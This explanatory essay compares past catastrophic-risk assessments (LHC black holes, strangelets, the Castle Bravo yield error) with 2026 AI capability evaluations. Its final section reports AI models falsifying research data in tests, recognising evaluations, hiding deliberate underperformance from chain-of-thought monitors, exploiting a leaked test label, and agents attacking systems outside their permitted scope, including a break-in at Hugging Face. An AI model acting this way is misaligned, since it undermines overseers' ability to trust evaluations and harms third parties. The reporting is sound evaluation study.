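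As the black hole grows, r eventually exceeds the size of the extra dimensions. Beyond that distance gravity follows Newton's law again and is extremely weak, so growth slows. With four or more extra dimensions (eight or more dimensions of spacetime), this happens before r reaches the size of an atom. The black hole would then need about 300 billion years to reach atomic scale, compared with the roughly 5 billion years the Sun has left, and would weigh about 100,000 tonnes by that time.

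With fewer extra dimensions they are larger, and the strong gravity lasts longer:

| Dimensions of space and time | Shortest time to become dangerous in the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5, with the extra one strongly curved | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | about 6 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
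| 8 to 11 | about 100 billion years | 10 million years (neutron star) |

For five and six dimensions, the calculation for the Earth does not rule out danger, so Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. A white dwarf would stop a neutral black hole that would fly through the Earth. In six dimensions, stopping the heaviest black hole that the LHC could conceivably make takes 6.5 × 10¹⁵ grams of matter per square centimetre of its path. A white dwarf with the mass of the Sun has twice that along its diameter. In seven dimensions, the star must be about 10% heavier.

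Cosmic rays should have made many such black holes in white dwarfs. Even if all the cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which spread their energy over 56 protons and neutrons, a suitable star would collect more than 5,000 in 10 million years. The most pessimistic version of the calculation still gives more than 100 in 50 million years. In the last phase of growth, where ordinary gravity applies, the black hole would consume a white dwarf about 19,000 times faster than it would the Earth. Astronomers have found white dwarfs more than a billion years old, so if the calculation is right, black holes that would threaten the Earth within the Sun's lifetime cannot exist.

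The 1946 calculation could use the largest possible cross section, but Giddings and Mangano had to be pessimistic in two opposite ways, assuming the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. For the distances at which gravity changes back to Newton's law, for example, they used the larger capture radius in the Earth and the smaller one in the star. Even so, the two results overlap and together cover every case. Growth in the Earth is safely slow if gravity becomes ordinary at less than about 200 ångströms (one ångström is about the radius of an atom), and the white dwarfs rule out stable black holes if it becomes ordinary at more than about 15 ångströms.

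Some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. White dwarfs count only if they are heavy, old and weakly magnetic, because a strong magnetic field drains energy from cosmic rays before they land. Giddings and Mangano list eight, but the mass of one of the best, which is 2.5 billion years old, is disputed. Radiation from infalling matter might also slow a black hole's growth in a star, though Giddings and Mangano find no sign of this and argue that it would be at least as likely to happen in the Earth. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further check, but a weaker one if cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that the danger remained, and Johnson writes that Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points but not all.

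Mangano said in a 2008 talk that a particular white dwarf would have had a chance of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ of surviving if dangerous black holes were possible. This kind of argument easily produces such small figures. If a star would be expected to have collected 100 deadly black holes, the chance that it collected none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg would point out, the chance of a mistake in the argument is far greater.

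The greater protection comes from having two arguments that share little physics, because a disaster would require both evaporation to fail and the calculation about stars to be wrong. Even without evaporation, Giddings and Mangano still relied on Newton's law at large distances, the behaviour of ordinary matter and the ages of stars. They could do so because they knew exactly which prediction was in doubt and had well-tested physics left to calculate with. Their result applies only to the energies they considered, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, had to repeat the exercise for a proposed collider seven times as powerful.

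### Strangelets: trusting a fitted model

For another supposed danger, strangelets, the reviewers relied on a model instead of asking what would happen if it failed. Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter with roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into strange matter and keep growing. Most theoretical studies suggest that a strangelet would decay within about a nanosecond, and a stable one would probably have a positive charge, which would repel nuclei. But Ellis and colleagues conceded that nobody had proved this rigorously.

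Nobody could calculate the properties of strange matter from first principles either, so the reviewers estimated how often collisions between heavy nuclei would produce a strangelet. They used a simple thermodynamic model in which particles emerge as if from a furnace. Its two main parameters, which physicists fit to the data, are the temperature T and the baryon chemical potential μ, which measures the excess of matter over antimatter. The model matched the proportions of many kinds of particle measured at RHIC, including a rare one with three strange quarks.

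In this model, each proton or neutron added to a nucleus makes it rarer by a factor of about

exp[−(m − μ)/T],

where m is the mass of a proton or neutron, 939 MeV in energy units. At the LHC the expected temperature was 165 MeV, nearly 2 trillion degrees, and μ was close to zero. The factor is then about 1 in 300. Ten such steps give about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. The reviewers allowed for 10¹⁰ suitable collisions over ten years, each producing some hundreds of protons and neutrons, and put the chance that the furnace would make even one ordinary nucleus of ten particles at about 10⁻¹³. They expected a strangelet of that size to be rarer still, so they treated the figure for the ordinary nucleus as an upper limit.

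That limit is valid only if the model is correct. A direct search at RHIC found fewer than one strangelet per million head-on collisions of gold nuclei. At that rate, 10¹⁰ collisions could still produce up to 10,000 strangelets, so the search alone cannot establish a limit near 10⁻¹³. The lower limit depends on the model's extrapolation from much lighter particles to strangelets, which nobody has observed.

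There were good reasons to trust the model. A separate calculation, in which nuclei form when protons and neutrons happen to come close together, gave similar results. The main mechanism that might have favoured strangelets needs long-lived hot matter rich in protons and neutrons, and RHIC produced the opposite. The excess of matter over antimatter also falls as the collision energy rises, so the LHC should make fewer strangelets than earlier machines had. The Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, has survived billions of years of collisions with heavy cosmic rays, though that argument depends on how fast any strangelets would be moving. Ellis and colleagues noted that a thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for a first test of the model. Those collisions would take less than a second at the machine's full rate, but the test could only happen after the experiment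 had begun.

### Who checked the work

The 2003 group's members came from CERN and five other institutions. Four of the five members of the 2008 group worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. Mangano was one of the four, and Johnson points out that Giddings had already arranged a visiting position at CERN. Ellis later told a journalist that the safety reviews were scientifically "a foregone conclusion", though he added that the community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate that its arguments were valid. CERN's chief scientific officer said that officials were told to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small, a claim that no upper bound supports.

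The president of CERN's governing council asked for an independent opinion. A panel of the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee (Braun-Munzinger, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues) gave one in *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. The five members were well qualified, but two had written work that the review they were assessing relied on. Peter Braun-Munzinger had helped to develop the thermodynamic model, and the review cited Gerard 't Hooft for the argument that a black hole must be able to decay into the particles that made it. Both would have found it hard to see mistakes in their own work.

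Two critics, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had trained as a nuclear physicist, also sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the LHC from starting, as Physics World reported. The court dismissed the lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction. When Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* appeared in 2009, no court had ruled on the merits of any lawsuit against the collider.

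## Castle Bravo: a 15-megaton yield and two explanations of the error

The atmosphere did not burn and the colliders did not destroy the Earth, but the experiments could have been harmless even if the safety calculations were badly flawed. A forecast of a bomb's yield can be checked more strictly, by comparing it with the measured yield. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Its designers at Los Alamos expected about 6 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), but it produced 15, the largest yield of any American test.

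For decades the usual explanation was that the designers had overlooked a nuclear reaction. In 2024 two Los Alamos physicists called that explanation false.

### The device

A hydrogen bomb has two stages. A fission bomb explodes first, and its radiation compresses and heats a second stage, where light nuclei fuse. In November 1952 the first full test of this design, Ivy Mike, used liquid deuterium and yielded a little over 10 megatons. The device needed refrigeration, weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building, so it was useless as a weapon. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a half-megaton device that a bomber could carry, and the Americans hurried to produce a deliverable bomb.

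The Bravo device, Shrimp, weighed 23,500 pounds. Its fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium that is solid at ordinary temperatures. Natural lithium is about 7.5% lithium-6, and the rest is lithium-7, an isotope with one more neutron. The designers wanted lithium-6, but the first American plant for separating it had only just started up. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, Shrimp's lithium was 37–40% lithium-6, so about 60% was lithium-7. Neutrons from the fusion split some of the natural uranium surrounding the fuel, and this fission supplied about 10 of the 15 megatons.

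### Where the 6 megatons came from

Accounts of the predicted yield differ. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7. Nuclear Weapon Archive lists 6 megatons with a range of 4 to 8, while *Castle Bravo revisited*, by the historian Wellerstein (2013), gives 6 megatons as the maximum that anyone predicted.

Shortly before the test, staff at Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory sent a teletype message to Alvin Graves, the scientific director of the test series, that appears to explain the figure. Their current method of calculation gave 6.5 megatons for Ivy Mike, which had produced about 10.5, so the method had underestimated Mike by a factor of 1.6. It gave 4.5 megatons for the new device, and multiplying that by 1.6 gives about 7. The staff thought that an estimate of 6.5 for the new device, which they reached by a more careful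 comparison with Mike, was slightly better.

The designers thus based their prediction on a calculated yield, which they raised because their method had underestimated one earlier test. They assumed that the method would be wrong by about the same factor for a smaller device with a different fuel. To reach 15 megatons, they would have had to multiply the calculated yield by 3.3.

They also sent Graves a higher value, which they did not expect but thought safety planning should allow for. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), a history of the test for the US Defense Department, dates this message to 18 February 1954 and reports that the designers thought the yield could be as large as 15 megatons. This is hard to reconcile with a range of 4 to 8 megatons. The range may describe the yields the designers considered likely, with the higher figure added as a safety margin. Kunkle worked at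 Los Alamos, which had some interest in showing that the result was "not a total surprise", but he and Ristvet cite the original message.

Either way, 6 megatons was a best estimate, not an upper bound, and the people running the test knew this. Their policy was to protect people against the maximum possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. In December 1953 William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test site, told his staff to position aircraft for a limit he had chosen himself, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented immediate deaths.

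### The harm, and a second wrong forecast

Fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from a nuclear cloud, reached several inhabited atolls to the east within hours. On Rongelap, about 100 nautical miles away, many people mistook the white powder for snow, and some played in it and ate it. The navy did not begin evacuating the islanders until 3 March. Radiation staff estimated whole-body doses of 175 rad on Rongelap, 69 on Ailinginae and 14 on Utirik; a few hundred rad can kill. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed islanders at about 665, and Brookings reports years of health problems, including birth defects. The fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, and made its 23 crew members ill, and one later died. Brookings attributes his death to radiation, while Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, notes a continuing dispute over whether his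 medical treatment was to blame.

The extra yield made the fallout worse but did not cause it. The height and shape of the cloud depend only weakly on yield, and a later 6.9-megaton test at Bikini sent its cloud to 94,000 feet and also contaminated Rongelap. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that Rongelap and Rongerik would have received fallout even if Bravo had performed as designed. They also reject the common story that the wind changed unexpectedly, because the forecast was off by only about 10 degrees at the heights that mattered most, which was within the normal error.

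The planners were too confident because they had drawn the wrong lesson from Ivy Mike. Before that test they had allowed for an outside chance of 50 megatons and had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Instruments recorded surprisingly little fallout because, as Wellerstein explains, most of it had blown north over open sea, where nobody was measuring. The planners of the next series concluded from the low readings that the precautions had been excessive, and with smaller budgets they set out to avoid evacuations. After Bravo, the scientific director, Graves, and the military commander, Clarkson, wrote that they had evacuated nobody beforehand because they expected no significant fallout on inhabited areas. They had planned for the largest plausible blast but relied on a best estimate for the fallout.

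### The lithium-7 explanation

Deuterium fuses most readily with tritium, a heavier and radioactive form of hydrogen. Tritium is expensive to make and half of it decays in about 12 years, so a bomb with lithium fuel makes its own while it burns:

1. A neutron strikes a lithium-6 nucleus and splits it into helium and tritium, releasing about 4.8 MeV.
2. The tritium fuses with deuterium from the same fuel, releasing 17.6 MeV. About 14 MeV of this goes to a new neutron.
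3. The new neutron can split another lithium-6 nucleus and repeat the cycle, or it can reach the uranium and split a nucleus there.

According to the usual explanation, the designers treated lithium-7 as inert. Slow neutrons cannot split it, but neutrons with more than about 3 MeV can, and those from fusion have far more. The reaction produces helium, tritium and a slower neutron. It absorbs about 2.5 MeV, but the tritium can then release 17.6 MeV when it fuses. The slower neutron can go on to split a lithium-6 nucleus, so one fast neutron can make two tritium nuclei where the designers had counted one. The extra tritium fuels more fusion, and the neutrons from that fusion split more uranium.

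Nuclear Weapon Archive calls this the "tritium bonus", and Wellerstein repeated the explanation in 2014. Harold Agnew, a scientist who took part in the test and later directed Los Alamos, was among those at the laboratory who gave the same explanation.

The simplest version, that the designers forgot about lithium-7, was always doubtful. Wellerstein pointed out in a 2013 reply to a reader that they already planned to test Runt, a device whose fuel was mostly lithium-7, so they must have made at least some calculations about the isotope. He thought they were unsure how well it would burn. They had so little confidence in Runt that as late as October 1953 they considered leaving it out of the series.

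### What Los Alamos knew about lithium-7

The answer depends partly on how well anyone had measured the reaction. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) traces the measurements through old laboratory reports and journals. Physicists had studied lithium-6 closely since the 1940s, but they took little interest in how 14 MeV neutrons affect either lithium isotope until 1953, probably because few laboratories had a source of such neutrons.

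A paper by G. M. Frye of Los Alamos, published on the day of the Bravo test, estimated the cross section for making tritium from lithium-7 at 50 millibarns, but covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. In July R. G. Thomas, also at Los Alamos, combined theory with mostly existing measurements and estimated the total cross section at 325 millibarns, give or take 75. Late that year his colleague M. E. Wyman exposed lithium to a known number of neutrons, extracted the tritium and counted its radioactive decays. He found about 300 millibarns, close to the modern value of 302.

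The known cross section therefore rose more than sixfold within months of the test. At 14 MeV, lithium-7 makes tritium about ten times as readily as lithium-6 does. Bates and Chadwick add that by 1954 physicists knew enough about lithium-7 nuclei to expect the reaction. Thomas relied mostly on existing data, so someone could perhaps have made a similar estimate before the test.

All this fits the usual explanation. The designers treated lithium-7 crudely, as Bates and Chadwick accept, and better data arrived just after the test. But a large cross section does not guarantee a large effect on the yield. Extra tritium adds little if the fuel flies apart before much of it can fuse, or if lithium-6 already supplies most of the tritium the fuel can burn in the time available. Finding out how much lithium-7 mattered required calculating the whole explosion.

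### The challenge of 2024

Bates and Chadwick report that nuclear explosion simulations using modern Los Alamos codes do not support the usual explanation. In these calculations, lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield, so neglecting it could not have made the prediction too low by a factor of two. The result contradicted an account found even in the laboratory's own documents, so they asked for a check at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's codes on the same problem and got similar results.

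This is strong evidence, since the codes draw on decades of nuclear tests and much better measurements than the designers had in 1954. But outsiders cannot easily examine it. The published paper gives no calculated yields, and the detailed study it cites has a report number that Los Alamos uses for controlled publications. Livermore's check is only partly independent, because the two laboratories share much of their nuclear data. Nobody appears to have published a reply disputing the result or confirming it from outside the laboratories.

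Bates and Chadwick speculate that the real cause may have been an error in the equations of state, which give a material's pressure at each density and temperature and so determine how far a given force will compress it. If the fuel or the metal around it was easier to compress than the designers assumed, the fuel would have become denser than expected. Nuclei collide more often in denser fuel, so more of them would have fused before the bomb blew itself apart. No laboratory in 1954 could reproduce the pressures inside a hydrogen bomb, so the designers had to rely heavily on theory for these equations.

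Few surviving documents show how the designers resolved the discrepancy at the time. Bates and Chadwick think the real reason "may never be fully understood".

### Evidence from the other tests

Two other tests in the same series, Romeo and Union, also exceeded their forecasts. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the predictions that the designers made before Bravo:

| Test | Lithium-7 share of the lithium | Predicted yield (range), megatons | Actual yield, megatons | Actual ÷ predicted |
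|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | about 60% | 6 (4–8) | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | 92.5% | 4 (1.5–7) | 11 | 2.8 |
| Union | 5% | 3–4 (1–6) | 6.9 | 1.7–2.3 |

Two other tests cast doubt on the usual lithium-7 explanation. Union's fuel contained hardly any lithium-7, but the designers still underestimated its yield by about half. For Ivy Mike, whose liquid fuel contained no lithium, the method in use in early 1954 gave only 6.5 megatons, when the actual yield was 10.5. The designers' method evidently had some fault unrelated to lithium-7.

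Lithium-7 may still explain part of the errors in the table. The largest error was for Romeo, which tested Runt and had the most lithium-7, and the smallest was for Union, which had the least. This is the order one would expect if lithium-7 had added to the error from a more general fault. But three tests of different designs are too few to establish a pattern, and the calculations that Bates and Chadwick describe deal only with Bravo.

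The method erred in both directions. Koon, a Livermore device, had a predicted yield of 1 megaton but produced 0.11, reportedly because a design flaw heated the fuel too early. Nectar, a less ambitious Los Alamos design, came within about 6% of its forecast. After Bravo, the designers doubled their estimate for Romeo to 8 megatons and raised the top of its range to 15. Romeo produced 11 megatons, well above the estimate but within the range.

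### An omitted reaction or a faulty model

If the usual explanation is right, the theory worked for the reactions the designers included, but they underestimated the lithium-7 reaction. Including it and measuring it with fast neutrons could have corrected the forecast, and physicists obtained good values within months. If Bates and Chadwick are right, including lithium-7 would have barely changed the forecast. In that case the error lay somewhere in the model of how the bomb compressed and burned, and nobody has identified it after seventy years. The designers had a warning, because their method had fallen short for Mike. They corrected for the size of that error without finding its cause, so they could not know whether the same correction would suit Shrimp.

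In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, observes that the physicists got one thermonuclear calculation right, the one about igniting the atmosphere, and one wrong, the yield of Castle Bravo. The new finding doesn't alter that count, since Bravo's yield was more than twice the prediction whatever the reason, but it does change the kind of mistake. An overlooked reaction would have been a direct warning about the 1946 report on the atmosphere, whose conclusion also depended on having considered every important reaction. A faulty equation of state would be a less direct warning, because the report's conclusion did not depend on calculating how far an explosion compresses solid fuel.

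Ord's comparison also pairs the 1946 worst-case calculation with a best estimate for Bravo. A worst-case calculation for Bravo would have assumed that all the fuel fused and all the uranium split. Perhaps a quarter of the fuel fused, releasing about 5 megatons, so complete fusion would have released about 20, plus the energy from the uranium's fission. That limit would have been far above the predicted 6 megatons, and it would not have depended on the equations of state.

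## How Anthropic and OpenAI judged their frontier models in 2026

AI developers know of no upper limit on what a model can do, comparable to the energy in a bomb's fuel, so they compare each new model with thresholds described in words. Anthropic and OpenAI each published such a judgment in September 2026. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the higher one. It also rated the risk from misalignment (harmful actions that a model takes without anyone asking for them) as "low". OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its policy, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

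### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind groups with more expertise and funding, and new weapons that might do far more damage than any past outbreak or attack.

The harder judgment in 2026 was about CB-2. In June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but fell short of CB-2, and admitted that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

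A month later, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 largely by comparing it with Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, so it too fell short of CB-2. This kind of comparison saves a lot of testing, but any mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. It also relies on overall ability being a good guide to one particular dangerous ability. The designers of Castle Bravo made a similar assumption when they applied the error in their Ivy Mike forecast to a different bomb.

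In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold to refer to expertise that only a small number of world-leading specialists have, and called the change a clarification. The new wording looks stricter, so a model that falls short of it might have met the old version.

### Risk ratings without numbers

Anthropic also states its misalignment ratings in words. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed what it calls sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It left out cases where people deliberately use the model to do harm, and rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

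These phrases have no probabilities attached. The summary at the front of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the alignment risk as "low", while a later section called it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. Without probabilities, nobody outside the company can tell whether "low" means twice as much risk as "very low" or a hundred times as much. Nor can they tell how much risk Anthropic meant by the "low" it gave Opus 5.5.

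Anthropic has sometimes let outsiders examine the reasoning behind such a rating. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's first sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. This was more useful than simple agreement because METR judged the conclusion separately from the reasons given for it.

### A laboratory trial with novices

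CB-1 depends on whether an AI system helps an inexperienced person in a real laboratory, and question-and-answer tests measure that only indirectly. Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI systems or one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus.

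About 4 of the 77 novices with AI help (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with about 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, although chance could have produced a difference of that size.

So few people finished that the main result cannot rule out a real effect. By a rough calculation, the completion rate could be anywhere from 9 percentage points higher in the internet group to 6 points higher in the AI group, and a gain of 6 points would nearly double the rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

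The trial also measured mid-2025 AI systems used by people who were new to them. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released stronger models, and the models judged in September were stronger again. A laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, so its results will usually apply to models that people have stopped using. This trial is better evidence about written tests than about later models. The 2025 systems already answered biology questions well, yet the novices who used them were no more likely to finish, so a high score on a written test does not establish that a model would help someone in the laboratory.

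### How OpenAI sets the pass marks in biology

OpenAI's policy has two levels for each kind of danger. In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical means it could help an expert create a new one or do the whole job without people. These levels roughly match CB-1 and CB-2.

OpenAI believes that novices are held back mostly by a lack of practical laboratory skill, so it tests for the High level with questions about experiments that have gone wrong. It based the pass marks on the scores of scientists who answered the same questions. For three of the tests, it used roughly the score that only the best fifth of them reached. The figures in the table are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

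| Subject of the questions | Questions | Experts tested | Pass mark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory methods | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 60 | number not given | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory methods | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

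Astra often declines to answer dangerous questions, and a refusal does not show whether it knew the answer. The last column gives its scores under OpenAI's worst-case assumption that it did. On the 60-question test, this raises the score by the equivalent of 16 questions, enough to pass. OpenAI treated Astra as High because it passed three of the four tests, but said that further laboratory trials might change its mind.

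To test Astra for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI had it predict the results of real experiments. In one test, it received data on 5,000 altered versions of a virus shell used in gene therapy and predicted how well another 1,100 would assemble. Astra scored 0.528, below the pass mark of 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. It also fell short on the other three tests, so OpenAI concluded that it had not reached the Critical level.

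This conclusion depends heavily on expert opinion. No experiment has shown that a model scoring 0.6 could help design a dangerous virus, or that one scoring 0.5 could not. OpenAI set the threshold scores for the three newest tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. Its earlier tests for the same level had hidden faults. In one, the model had to pick working proteins from groups of five without knowing how many worked. OpenAI later noticed that a label in the test's software revealed the number, and that some unfinished versions of the model had used it.

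### Why OpenAI called Astra Critical in cybersecurity

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs strong safeguards while it is still in development, even if the company never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important computer systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

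In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had this ability. By 1 September it had enough evidence to say that Astra did.

Part of the evidence came from practice tasks. Astra scored 100% on a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different published flaw in the same software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement set of 20 serious flaws that became public too recently for Astra to have learned them. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found two previously unknown flaws.

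| Test | Who ran it | Tasks | Solved by Astra | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what software does without its source code | OpenAI | 262 | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking out of restricted software environments | OpenAI | 22 | 10 | 1 |
| Finding and attacking flaws in real products | Irregular | 226 | 86 | 34 |
| Long attacks with many steps | Irregular | 10 | 9 | 6 |

In the first row, a task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, and in the last row, it counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once.

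OpenAI's own security specialists tested Astra against a well-protected product in current use because practice tasks could not show how it would perform there. They gave the model a goal, ordinary research tools and the source code of a widely used browser, then watched for safety problems without offering ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the specialists found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took 12 hours to gain full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

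Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, also found serious flaws but reported no successful attack on a fully protected target. Neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest tasks. OpenAI's policy refers to "many" well-protected systems without giving a number, and its specialists had shown success against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI decided that this was enough, which obliged it to apply stricter safeguards.

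Tests suit this kind of decision because a single successful attack proves the ability. A finding that a model is below a threshold, as with CB-2 or Astra's biology, has to rely on failed attempts, which are weaker evidence.

After classifying Astra as Critical, OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough to release it. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software watches for misuse and can stop a conversation. Four private companies searched for ways around the whole system and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI's own searches had found some, which it then took steps to block. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviewed a longer internal report and made a recommendation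 to the company's leaders, who concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. They published no probability of such harm and no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

### When a model recognises a test

Astra's safeguards depend partly on how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. OpenAI describes the model's own good behaviour as its main protection, with monitoring as a second layer. The evidence for good behaviour comes from tests, which are informative only if the model would act the same way outside them.

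Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually detect it by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, had three days to examine Astra in six simulated situations. Astra's chain of thought mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. When Astra was set to reason for as long as possible, the figure was 50.6%.

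In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, because there was so much evaluation awareness and so little time for testing.

A low rate of misbehaviour across all tests could hide a much higher rate in the tests a model doesn't recognise. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.17% of test runs and always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, it misbehaves in 0.34% of the rest, which is still small. If it recognises 99% of them, it misbehaves in 17% of the rest. The conclusion therefore depends on the share of tests the model recognises, and the chain of thought gives only a minimum for that share, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

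OpenAI tried to deal with this by making its tests resemble real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra continue each from the same point, while another AI system simulated the computer's replies. Astra took a seriously inappropriate action in 34 cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. This would not exclude tasks in which a model recognized a test without writing it down.

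The possibility that a model recognizes a test without writing so in its reasoning is harder to dismiss for Astra than for its predecessors. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught nearly all such cases with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. Because Astra was following instructions, this is evidence that it can hide deliberate underperformance, not that it tends to. Still, judging a model to be below a threshold assumes that it did not underperform on purpose, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to do so in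 secret.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The Institute put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's reasoning often noted, correctly, that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had worked this out, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. But the Institute pointed out that, in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated and then attacked them.

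### Putting the four questions to both companies

OpenAI had no tested theory, but it had a partial check that Astra would behave in use as it did in testing. It gave an AI judge pairs of task records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and the company warns that outside users will do different things. Anthropic had seen Fable 5 in general use only with the safeguards in place, and only a few chosen partners had used the version without them.

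The lists of hazards have grown in response to events. In its card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic added two ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, by undermining research at other AI companies and the decisions of major governments. OpenAI's scenarios for Astra included an attack program that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of power or water systems, and a break-in at international financial institutions.

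Testing a capable AI model can itself cause an accident, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not have ignited the atmosphere by doing calculations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work on long tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting hacking exercises. Astra was not one of these agents. OpenAI then built a test around the same exercises and added a tempting target that the models were forbidden to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs at its highest setting, and Astra attacked it in none. OpenAI cautioned that this did not show Astra would respect every limit in other situations.

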